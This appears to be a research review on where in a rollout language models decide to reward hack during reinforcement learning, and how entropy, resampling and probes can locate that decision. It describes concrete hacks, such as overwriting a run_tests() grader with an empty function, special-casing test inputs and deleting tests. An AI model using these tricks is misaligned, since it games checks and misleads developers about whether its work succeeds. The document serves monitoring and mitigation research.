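# Do Language Models Decide to Reward Hack at a Few Identifiable Tokens During Training?

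## Reward hacking and how reinforcement learning assigns credit to tokens

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in how a training environment computes it, without doing the intended task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program makes attempts, a rule gives each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to write code, solve mathematics problems and operate software, and some models also learn reward hacks in the process.

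*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to a gap between what developers want, which nobody can measure directly, and a proxy that the training code can compute, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. Hacking begins when training shifts a model towards outputs that score higher on the proxy but do worse on the real objective.

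Current models still do this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that hard-code answers to the automated tests checking their work, or attack the tests themselves. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 ordinary tasks. Such rates don't show where in a response the hack originates. To ask that question precisely, one needs to know how a model writes text and what training does with it.

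### Writing one token at a time

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A rollout is one complete attempt, including any reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. Two rollouts from the same prompt can end very differently because the draws differ.

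Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is at one position:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of the j-th token in the vocabulary, and the natural logarithm gives entropy in nats. If only two tokens are possible at a position and they are equally likely, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It falls to 0.33 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, to 0.06 at 99% and 1%, and to zero when one token is certain.

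Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that the open model Qwen3-8B wrote on competition mathematics problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, meaning the model was all but certain of them. Only 20% exceeded 0.672 nats, which is close to an even choice between two options. The most uncertain tokens, known as forking tokens because the text can continue from them in different directions, were often connecting words such as "however", "since" and "suppose". Word endings and fragments of source code had low entropy. Coding hacks consist largely of source code, so once a hack is under way, most of its tokens may also have low entropy.

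As *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, a position can have high entropy even when one token is far more likely than any other, if the remaining probability is spread over many alternatives. If one token has probability 0.9 and a thousand others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 1.0 nats, more than for a coin toss, but the model still samples the same token nine times in ten. Even when the top tokens are equally likely, the choice between them may not matter, as when the same program follows either "thus" or "so".

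### One task and three ways to pass it

For *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. One problem is to find the median of two sorted arrays. Its prompt includes two worked examples and a notice that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". A response receives a reward of 3.0 for passing every test and 0.5 for code that compiles.

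The model is meant to earn the full reward of 3.5 by writing a method that finds the median of any two sorted arrays. It can instead special-case the tests, using lines such as `if nums1 == [1, 3] and nums2 == [2]: return 2.0` to return the expected answers without solving the general problem. This works only if it knows or can guess the grader's inputs. Finally, it can define a new `run_tests()`. In this environment that definition replaces the grader's, so a function whose entire body is `pass` earns the full reward even when the median method is wrong.

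Wong and colleagues left a loophole that let the model overwrite the test function. They count a response as a reward hack when its code passes the model's own version of the function but fails the real tests. Some of the fake versions returned at once, some printed test values without checking them, and some hard-coded answers to a few cases and checked only those. On the standard problem set, every training run without a monitor ended in hacking.

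Larger environments offer more ways to hack the reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which covers tasks built from real software repositories, lists modifying or deleting tests, special-casing test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. It studies agents that try to recover the finished fix from the repository instead of working it out.

### What one training step does

Wong and colleagues trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the model writes a group of rollouts, 16 in the LeetCode environment, and the environment scores each one. GRPO then converts the reward rᵢ of rollout i into an advantage, the number that tells the update how strongly to reinforce or discourage that rollout:

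Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that three of the 16 rollouts solve the median problem, one overwrites `run_tests()`, and twelve compile but fail. The three honest solutions and the hack each get a reward of 3.5, and the failures each get 0.5. The mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.30, so the hack gets the same advantage as the honest solutions, +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58.

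If the problem is too hard and the hack is the only success, the hack's advantage rises to +3.87. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) covers the case where rewards take only two values. The advantage of a success is then √((1 − q)/q), where q is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. This fits the results Wong and colleagues got when they varied difficulty. All unmonitored runs hacked on the standard problems, where the model's starting performance was 20%, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where it started at 49%. They suggest that correct answers supply a competing signal.

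If all 16 rewards for a prompt are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026, *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*). When a model already hacks successfully in every rollout of a prompt, the reward therefore neither reinforces nor discourages the hack.

The update applies the same advantage to every token of the rollout. *DRACO* (2026) describes the advantage as a multiplier. A positive advantage makes each token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. In the example, the hack's advantage of +1.73 applies to `def run_tests` and equally to the import lines, the indentation and the median method above it. Mishra and colleagues state as a theorem that, with a single reward at the end, the advantage does not depend on the token's position.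 GRPO can therefore rank rollouts but cannot identify which token inside a rollout mattered.

The same multiplier changes some tokens more than others. A model computes a raw score for each token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the update's direct effect on the sampled token's score is proportional to A(1 − p), where A is the advantage and p is the token's probability before the update. This quantity falls from half the advantage at p = 0.5 to a hundredth of it at p = 0.99. Tokens that were already nearly certain therefore change very little, which is one reason to expect training to make large changes at only a few positions.

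Averaging over many rollouts also provides some information about which tokens affect the reward that a single rollout can't. An import line appears in hacks, honest solutions and failures alike, so its positive and negative updates largely cancel. The opening of a `run_tests()` definition appears mostly in rewarded rollouts, so its updates add up. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves more generally that, with large groups, the expected GRPO update credits each token according to how much it changed the chance of success, even though the algorithm never measures those changes. Mishra and colleagues' description of uniform credit as a failure is fair for any one rollout, but over a long training run the updates accumulate on the tokens that affect the reward.

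The proof does not show how many such tokens there are. One token might raise the chance of a hack from 5% to 95% and receive most of the credit, or three hundred tokens might each raise it by 0.3 percentage points and share the credit. The change a token makes to this chance is called its outcome shift, which can be estimated by resampling the response with and without that token.

Training usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, typically a copy from before training. The penalty subtracts from the training objective a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models' next-token distributions are. Shao and colleagues set the multiplier at 0.04. The penalty applies to all drift, not specifically to hacks, and the models Wong and colleagues trained with one still hacked.

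### Activations and probes

Besides the text, the model's internal activations also provide evidence about a rollout. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes at each position. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from them.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe for yes-or-no questions. It takes the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, and averages them separately for the questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and those it answers "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point in that direction.

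Probes can also target reward hacking. The monitor in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) gives each token a probability of hacking, averages these probabilities over the reasoning or the answer, and flags the response if the average reaches 0.5. Averaging makes the classification of the whole response more stable but discards information about when the signal appeared.

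Even a probe that fires at the expected time may be detecting the word the model is about to write rather than the answer it will end on. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates the two by reading activations just before a model names a wrong candidate, in rollouts that end with the right one. Similarly, a probe that fires immediately before `def run_tests` may have detected only the next few tokens, rather than an earlier decision to reward hack.

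### Where the decision could lie

The question is where in a rollout the model chooses to hack. "Choice" and "decision" are shorthand here for whatever makes the hack likely, whether or not the model deliberates.

The decision to reward hack could happen at a few tokens. In the median task, an obvious candidate is the end of the method, where the response can stop or continue with `def run_tests`. If the method is wrong and the response continues with those tokens, the hack is nearly complete.

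The decision to reward hack could instead build up over many tokens, as a long attempt goes badly and each further line makes a shortcut a little more likely. *Why2Speak* (2026) provides evidence that decisions can form during reasoning, though it studied a different kind of decision, in which models must either intervene or abstain. For most of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision little better than a baseline that used only the text. The probe's accuracy then rose sharply near the end, to 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This late jump looks more like a turning point than a slow accumulation.

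The model could also make the choice before it begins its response. When the *Why2Speak* model ran with its reasoning switched off, a probe at the same prompt position predicted the decision almost perfectly, scoring 0.997. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in reasoning models that can call external tools. In some cases, before the model wrote any reasoning tokens, a probe could predict whether it would call a tool. Altering the activations along the corresponding direction flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. None of these results concerns reward hacking, but Wong and colleagues trained their model to answer without written reasoning, so it could plausibly commit early in their environment too. If it does, the visible tokens only carry out a choice it has already made.

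Finally, the choice could be made without appearing in the written reasoning, and here the evidence does concern hacking. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on mathematics problems with a hint in the prompt learned to copy the hint, and failed when the hint was removed or replaced. Its written reasoning did not reveal that it was copying. Such a mismatch between written reasoning and behavior is usually called unfaithful reasoning. Not all hacking is hidden this way. MIRI cites a finding by the researcher Kunvar Thaman that 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. A choice missing from the reasoning can still be made early, late or gradually.

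Developers would benefit most if the model chose to hack at a few identifiable tokens. A monitor could then examine those positions closely and skip the rest. Training could penalise the tokens that begin the fake test function without penalising any sound code in the same rollout. A steering method, which alters activations while the model writes, could intervene only at those positions. To stop the hack, a monitor or steering method would have to recognise the positions as the model reaches them, and entropy alone is a coarse guide. At the entropy threshold of 0.672 from Wang and colleagues, a typical 1,000-token stretch of mathematical reasoning contains about 200 forking tokens. If hacking rollouts contain a similar share, nearly all of their forking tokens could be irrelevant to the hack.

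## How to measure where a hack is decided

Finding the few tokens that might decide a hack requires measuring both the model's uncertainty when it chooses a token (token entropy) and the token's influence on the outcome (outcome shift). Policy divergence, which is easy to confuse with both, measures how much training changes the model's probabilities for the next token, usually as the KL divergence between the distributions before and after training.

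A monitor or a targeted penalty depends on finding the positions with large outcome shifts, which takes by far the most compute of the three measurements. Estimating a single outcome shift can take hundreds of new rollouts. Policy divergence takes one more pass over the text with the second model, and entropy takes almost no extra compute because the model already calculates the probabilities as it generates text. Researchers therefore often use entropy as a stand-in for outcome shift.

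### The hack probability curve

Let hₜ be the chance that a rollout ends in a hack, given the prompt and the first t tokens of the response. The starting value h₀ is the chance before the model has written anything. The final value is 1 if the rollout is a hack and 0 if it is not. The values in between trace the hack probability curve, and the outcome shift at position t is one step of it:

dₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁

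In the median task, the curve might stay near 0.2 while the model writes its method, jump when the response continues with `def run_tests`, and remain near 1 until the end.

The studies in this section measured curves for correct answers to ordinary questions, but the same definitions and mathematics apply to reward hacks. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) found a sharp jump when GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had to identify an actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all the resampled responses ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Bigelow and colleagues use "forking token" only for tokens that change the outcome like this, whereas *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* uses it for any token with high entropy.

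If the model makes its choice before it begins to write, the probability of a hack at that point, h₀, is already close to 0 or 1, and the tokens that follow change it little. h₀ has to be measured separately for each prompt, because a model that hacks in half of all rollouts may have an h₀ of 0.5 on every prompt, or it may always hack on half the prompts and never on the others.

The curve also works when the written reasoning is unfaithful. If a model answers without tools, token sampling is the only source of randomness in the response. Any sampled token that affects whether the model hacks therefore moves the curve, even if the text never mentions hacking. In agent tasks, tool results can move it too.

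### Measuring concentration

Before the software draws the next token, the expected outcome shift is always zero. If the next token were going to raise the chance of a hack on average, the current value of the curve would already include that rise. It follows that shifts at different positions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final outcome:

E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] = h₀(1 − h₀)

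The right-hand side is the variance of a variable that equals 1 with probability h₀ and 0 otherwise, so the total is fixed for each prompt, however long the response. The concentration share is the fraction of this total that comes from the few positions with the largest expected squared shifts in each rollout, averaged over rollouts. It is near 1 when the hack is decided at a few tokens and near 0 when the decision is spread over many.

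Suppose that h₀ is 0.2 in the median task and that nothing before the end of the method affects the chance of a hack. At that point the model writes `def run_tests` 20% of the time, which lifts h to 0.95. Otherwise it ends its response as usual, which lowers h to 0.0125. These values average to 0.2, as they must. The expected squared shift is

0.2 × (0.95 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.0125 − 0.2)² ≈ 0.141

The total is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so this one fork accounts for about 88% of the decision. If every token instead moved the curve up or down by 0.01, it would take 1,600 tokens to reach the same total, and the top ten would account for less than 1% of it.

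The expected squared shift at a position averages over every token the model could have written there, not only the one it did write. This matters for hacks that build up gradually. Suppose that at each of forty positions, the model writes a token that had probability 0.9 and raises the chance of a hack by 0.01, while the alternative would have lowered it by 0.09. The chance of a hack rises by 0.4 in total, though each step looks negligible. Squaring the observed step gives only 0.0001 per position. The expected squared shift is nine times larger because it includes the larger drop that the alternative would have caused.

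Earlier in the method, the model names a list `merged` 20% of the time and `combined` 80% of the time. Unlike the `run_tests` fork, this choice has no effect on the hack. Suppose training raises the 20% option to 80% at one of these two positions.

| | `def run_tests` or a normal ending | `merged` or `combined` |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy before training | 0.50 nats | 0.50 nats |
| Chance of a hack after each option | 0.95 or 0.0125 | 0.2 or 0.2 |
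| Share of the decision | 88% | 0% |
| Policy divergence after training | 0.83 nats | 0.83 nats |
| Hack rate after training | 76% | 20% |

The two positions have the same entropy and the same policy divergence, but only one of them affects whether the model hacks. A position adds to the hacking a model learns only if training changes the choice there and the newly favoured tokens lead to more hacks than the ones they replace. Training can also change a choice that has little to do with the outcome. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, in ordinary reasoning, reinforcement learning made a model steadily more certain of the first token of its response, although that token was only weakly related to whether the answer was correct. A fork can also decide whether the model hacks and still have zero policy divergence, if the odds there are the same before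 and after training.

### Why a decisive token needs some entropy

A token can't have a large expected effect if the model was nearly certain to write it. To see how strong this limit is, let H be the entropy at a position. The token cannot provide more information about the outcome than it contains, so the mutual information between token and outcome is at most H. This mutual information is also the average KL divergence between the outcome's probabilities after the token and before it. For an outcome with two possibilities, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts that divergence at 2d² or more, where d is the outcome shift. Combining these steps gives

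E[d²] ≤ H / 2

The expected squared shift is therefore at most half the token entropy in nats. The `run_tests` fork satisfies this, since its expected squared shift is 0.141 and the limit is 0.25. When h₀ is 0.2, a position needs at least 0.16 nats of entropy to account for half of the decision. About half the tokens in Qwen3-8B's mathematical reasoning have less than 0.01 nats, and at the same h₀ a token like that could account for at most about 3% of the decision.

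This gives a developer a reason to skip the most certain positions when looking for a single decisive token, but the entropy cutoff has to be low. The 0.672 threshold from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* would exclude the `run_tests` fork, which has an entropy of 0.50 nats. Rare hacks require an even lower cutoff. If a model hacks in 1% of rollouts and a single token fully determines whether it does, that token has an entropy of only 0.056 nats.

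The bound also applies to only one position at a time, so it allows thirty-two tokens with 0.01 nats each to carry the entire total of 0.16 between them. Small chances do add up in practice. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the probability that GPT-3.5 would finish a response without drawing any token that would have greatly changed its distribution of answers. The average for each of seven tasks was only 13% to 33%, even though most of those tokens were individually unlikely.

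### Why an uncertain token may decide nothing

High entropy at a token means the outcome could shift a lot depending on which token is sampled, but not that it will. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) note in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* that a model comparing figures in financial reports may split its probability between "company" and "company's" without any effect on its verdict.

Pang and colleagues therefore test uncertain positions by resampling. At the positions with the highest entropy, they substitute other likely tokens and let the model continue from each. They count a position as a fork only if enough of the continuations reach a different final answer from the original response. This improves on entropy but lacks a control, because they do not compare these continuations with new ones that keep the original token. In the median example, suppose a rollout ended in a hack and we resample from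 the variable name. About 80% of continuations will now end without a hack, whether the model writes `merged` or `combined`. The test would flag the variable name as a fork because the outcome was still open at that point, even though the choice of name made no difference.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, examined how often uncertainty coincides with planning. They defined planning tokens as those in phrases that steer the reasoning and recur across many successful solutions, such as "let's try a different approach". Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected variations in phrasing or calculation. We would expect this pattern if a model must be uncertain to make a decision but most of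 its uncertainty is about other things. The evidence is indirect because the classification depends on a phrase's wording, not on whether the phrase changed the answer.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) directly compares entropy with the outcome. It follows one solution by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, an open reasoning model, to a competition geometry problem. At each of 128 line breaks, the study generated 16 completions and recorded how many reached the correct answer. Six of the ten line breaks with the highest entropy fell in the last quarter of the solution, where the wording could still vary but all 16 completions from every line break were correct.

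That solution is only one example, but results across four models also suggest that entropy hardly helped in finding the places where the outcome changed. The researchers tried to reconstruct the curve from the ten points that each selection method chose. On the AIME mathematics competition, choosing by entropy gave an average error of 4.10, against 4.09 for a simple rule based on line breaks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the errors were 6.04 for entropy and 6.06 for line breaks.

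Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) found in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* that high-entropy tokens also tend to occur close together. They started new attempts at mathematics problems from selected points in earlier attempts. Starting from the most uncertain tokens produced a correct solution 12.0% of the time, compared with 13.3% for evenly spaced points and 17.3% for the beginnings of the most uncertain sentences. A search for the origin of a hack could similarly waste its tests on ten tokens of one awkward phrase and miss the deciding token two hundred tokens later.

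### Estimating the curve by resampling

The direct way to estimate an outcome shift is to stop a response just before and just after a piece of text, let the model finish it many times from each point, and compare the results. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) does this for sentences of mathematical reasoning, with 100 rollouts from each point. It defines a sentence's "resampling importance" as the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers. A hack either happens or doesn't, so one can subtract the two hack rates instead, as *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) does for another yes-or-no decision.

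When the model restarts just before a sentence, it may write the same sentence again. The two sets of rollouts are then nearly identical, so the sentence appears unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also calculate a "counterfactual importance", which uses only the restarts where the new sentence has a different meaning.

For a single token with probability p, the outcome shift equals (1 − p) times the difference from the alternative, which is the hack rate with the token minus the hack rate with its alternatives. In the median example, `def run_tests` has an outcome shift of 0.75 and a difference from the alternative of about 0.94. Outcome shifts are the right choice for measuring concentration because only they obey the sum rule above. The difference from the alternative is more useful for estimating what would happen if a steering method blocked the token.

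Interrupting the model and making it answer immediately takes less compute than full resampling, but the two methods rank sentences differently. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations had the largest effects with forced answers, while plans and changes of direction had larger effects than calculations with full resampling. A plan may lead to a calculation that the model has not yet done, so an early answer would miss the plan's effect. It could also miss a hack that the model has settled on but not yet worked out how to code. Forced answers can still help slightly in choosing where to resample. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, the average error on AIME was 4.07 with forced answers and 4.10 with entropy.

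### The cost of testing every token

The responses that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 rollouts at every sentence takes about 14,400 rollouts per response, and doing so at every token would take about 420,000. If the average continuation is half as long as the response, the token-level analysis would generate almost 900 million tokens for one response. This number rises with the square of the response's length, since a response twice as long has twice as many positions and continuations twice as long. To study hacks, one would also have to run each rollout's code against the real tests.

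In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested every token in seven small models' responses to mathematics problems, looking for tokens that sharply reduced the chance of a correct answer. With 64 rollouts per position, testing 1,610 responses took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs, or about two and a half hours per response. It took this long even though they stopped testing a response once its success rate had stayed at zero for 20 tokens.

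Even this much sampling leaves large errors. When the true hack rate is near h and each estimate uses n rollouts, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two rates is

1.96 × √(2h(1 − h) / n)

For rates near 0.5, the margin is about 0.31 with 20 rollouts on each side and 0.14 with 100. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 770 on each side. With the 16 completions used for the OLMo solution, the margin is about 0.35 near a rate of 0.5 and 0.28 near 0.8. The shifts reported for the selected line breaks in that solution were all 0.25 or smaller, so any one of them could be noise. The evidence that the outcome is settled by the end is much stronger, because every completion was correct at consecutive line breaks.

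Sampling error especially distorts the concentration share. Errors in the shifts tend to cancel, but their squares are always positive, so they add up. Suppose the curve stays near 0.2 for 1,000 tokens and each point comes from 100 rollouts. Noise adds about 0.0032 to each squared shift, or 3.2 in total, which is twenty times the true total of 0.16. The decision will then look spread out even if it happened at one token. One remedy is to estimate each shift twice, from separate batches of rollouts, and multiply the two estimates instead of squaring one. The errors in the two batches are independent, so their products tend to cancel.

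Searching for the largest shift creates the opposite problem. If the curve is flat at 0.5 for 1,000 tokens and each gets 100 rollouts, the largest apparent rise will typically be about 0.23. A researcher who reports only that token will report a fork where there is none. A real fork found this way will usually look larger than it is, because a token is more likely to show the largest shift when chance has inflated its estimate.

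Ko and colleagues guarded against this by counting a drop only if it exceeded 0.1 by a further margin for sampling error, which in practice required a drop of at least 0.18. But near a success rate of 0.5, chance alone produces a large enough drop about once in 300 comparisons, and they made comparisons at every token of 1,610 responses. They found 709 "cliff tokens", but only 202 remained when they raised the base threshold from 0.1 to 0.2.

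Many of the 709 can't be real. By the figures Ko and colleagues give for each model, about 29% were tokens that the model had been more than 99% certain to write. The factor (1 − p) means that such a token can't move the curve by more than 0.01, far less than the 0.18 needed to count. Sampling noise is therefore a better explanation than Ko and colleagues' interpretation, which is that these tokens are a distinct type of failure called deterministic cliffs.

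Other cliffs were clearly real. Ko and colleagues found the first cliff in each incorrect response, then checked it with new rollouts. On a set of grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer 60% of the time when restarted just before the cliff, but only 23% of the time when restarted just after it. The chance errors that helped a token qualify as a cliff don't carry over to new rollouts, so the new rollouts give a fair estimate of the average effect.

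The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search that takes less compute, a binary search for tokens that sharply change the chance of a correct answer. It estimates that chance at both ends of a stretch of text and divides the stretch further only if the two estimates differ enough. Finding a single jump in 1,000 tokens takes only about ten halvings. The method can miss changes that cancel out, such as when a model starts towards a hack and then abandons it. Bigelow and colleagues instead fit a statistical model to the whole curve and look for lasting changes in its level or slope. Because this uses neighbouring points, a single noisy estimate has less influence. They still needed about a million tokens per response.

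To find where a hack is decided, an experimenter could run 100 rollouts at each sentence, test only the tokens inside the sentence with the largest shift, and then measure the best candidate again with about 800 new rollouts on each side. For a response as long as those in *Thought Anchors*, this takes roughly 19,000 rollouts, less than a twentieth of what testing every token would take. It would find a hack that is decided at a single token, provided that the token moves the curve enough for its sentence to stand out in the first step. If the decision is spread over many sentences, none of them will stand out, and the experimenter will need many more rollouts to tell a gradual climb from noise.

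## Which tokens reinforcement learning changes

Training could teach a model to reward hack by changing its next-token probabilities a lot at a few trigger tokens or slightly at every token. A forum commenter who posed this question suspected the first, and guessed that exactly one direction in the model's activations would drive the hacking. If the changes are instead spread across every token, a monitor may have no particular token to examine.

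Many small changes in token probabilities can add up to a large one. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of their policy divergences at each position. In the median task, raising the chance of `def run_tests` from 20% to 80% contributes 0.83 nats at one position. If training instead raised one of two options from 50% to 55% at each of 300 earlier word choices, each change would contribute only 0.005 nats, but together they would contribute 1.5. A researcher who lists the positions that changed most would find the change at `def run_tests` but miss the 300 smaller ones, so they also need to test which changes affect behaviour.

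Nearly all the evidence comes from models that earned their reward by answering mathematics problems correctly.

### How few positions change

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models answered problems from the AIME competition, and at every position in their answers, the researchers compared the base and trained models' probabilities for the next token. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that ranges from 0 to about 0.69 nats. The change at the `run_tests` fork would score 0.19.

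The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for the version trained with GRPO and at more than 83% for the version trained with DAPO, a variant that drops the KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. On average, the divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose a little again at the end. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given text, changed many more positions.

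Part of this sparsity arises because both models are given the same preceding text. Once the trained model has written the first half of a line, the base model will often finish it the same way. The same should happen in a hack. After `def run_tests():`, an honest model would probably also write a function body, so the divergence inside the fake test function could be small even though every token there is part of the hack.

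When training changes the model's top choice of token, the new choice is usually one that was already likely under the base model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan et al., 2026) compared four pairs of base and trained models on mathematics problems. The two models' top choices differed at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, where the trained model's choice ranked about second on average in the base model. The base model's entropy at these positions was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly found, in a small sample of 2,048 tokens, that the 10% with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3% of the total change. Change is less closely tied to high entropy under DAPO, which in *Sparse but Critical* also changed some tokens where the base model's entropy was low.

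Wang and colleagues, whose *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* supplied the 0.672-nat threshold for forking tokens, tested whether training needs the low-entropy tokens. They ran DAPO but applied the update only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Qwen3-32B then scored 63.5% on AIME 2024 and 56.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 55.8% and 45.6% when the update covered every token. Qwen3-14B gained about five points on each test, and Qwen3-8B stayed about level. Updating Qwen3-8B only on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse.

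This experiment identifies which tokens are useful to train on, but not where the model's behaviour changes. All positions share the same weights, so an update at one token can alter the probabilities at another. The low-entropy tokens also provided little training signal, because the direct update to a token shrinks as its probability approaches 1. A rare hack is an exception, because the token that starts it is improbable even though the entropy at that position can be very low. Wang and colleagues' rule would probably drop that token even in the rollout where the hack earned a high reward.

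### Swapping tokens between two models

To find out which changes matter, the Qwen Pilot Team swapped tokens between the base and trained models while they wrote. The procedure would work just as well on a model that hacks:

1. The base model starts a response. At each position, both models compute their next-token probabilities from the same text.
2. If the two distributions are close, the software draws the token from the base model. If their divergence exceeds a threshold, it draws from the trained model.
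3. Both models read the new token as part of the text, and the process repeats.
4. Once the response has used up a fixed number of swaps, the base model writes the rest alone, and the researchers grade the answer.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, with the trained model writing and the base model supplying tokens at the positions where the two diverged. On AIME 2024, *Sparse but Critical* reports these results, counting only swaps that changed the token:

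| Model that writes | Source of swapped tokens | Swaps per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | GRPO version | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| GRPO version | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO version | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO version | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

The first and third rows are evidence against the hypothesis that the gain comes from many small changes, at least for mathematics. The base model generated all the text except the swapped tokens, so the rest of the text had none of the small adjustments that training had made. If the gain had depended on those adjustments, accuracy would have stayed low.

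With a threshold of zero, the software would use the trained model's token wherever the two models differed, which would guarantee full recovery. The finding is that so few swaps were needed. A similar guarantee weakens the headline result of Akgül and colleagues. They had each model always write its most likely token, replaced the base model's choice wherever the trained model's differed, and matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. This procedure reproduces the trained model's answer token by token, so the match was almost guaranteed. Their control is more informative because it shows that inserting a random alternative from the base model's top 20 tokens did no better than the base model alone.

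Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided this problem by sampling from the base model wherever its top choice matched the trained model's. At the other positions, about 4% of tokens, they used the trained model's top choice. With Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

The first token alone accounted for 35% of that gain. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other swaps, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Later swaps added another 5.2 percentage points.

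The mixed responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so a four per cent swap rate means that the trained model's token replaced the base model's at roughly 250 positions in each response. In *Sparse but Critical*, accuracy also rose steadily with the number of swaps. The Qwen Pilot Team takes this as evidence that the gain is spread over multiple decision points. That may be right, but average accuracy would also rise smoothly if each response depended on a single token, because that token would come early in some responses and late in others. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to resample before and after individual swaps and measure how much each swap changes the outcome.

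### Which measure finds the important tokens

Entropy and divergence describe a position, whichever token the model goes on to write there. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), also from the Qwen Pilot Team, proposes a measure that depends on the token:

Δ = ln p(token, trained model) − ln p(token, base model)

If training raises the probability of `def run_tests` from 20% to 80% and lowers that of a normal ending from 80% to 20%, then Δ is ln 4, or +1.39, for `def run_tests` and −1.39 for the normal ending. The divergence is the same whichever one is sampled.

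The researchers sampled each token from a base model and replaced it with a sample from the trained model if a chosen measure passed a threshold. On AIME 2024, with three pairs of models, replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy when the tokens were chosen by Δ. Choosing by divergence took more replacements, and entropy took more still. Replacing tokens at random improved accuracy much more slowly.

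Some of Δ's advantage comes from how the rule picks tokens to replace. At the `run_tests` fork, a rule based on divergence replaces the base model's token every time, including the 20% of cases where the base model has already written `def run_tests`. A rule based on Δ skips those cases and replaces only tokens that training made less likely. The Δ rule is better for counting how many choices have to change, but it needs both models. Developers can have both during training by keeping a copy of the starting model, and they could look in highly rewarded rollouts for tokens whose Δ is rising fast.

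Entropy can still be useful, and computing it requires only the base model. Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats. This matched the trained model on one of the four pairs of base and trained models and came close on another. Across all four, they intervened on between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens.

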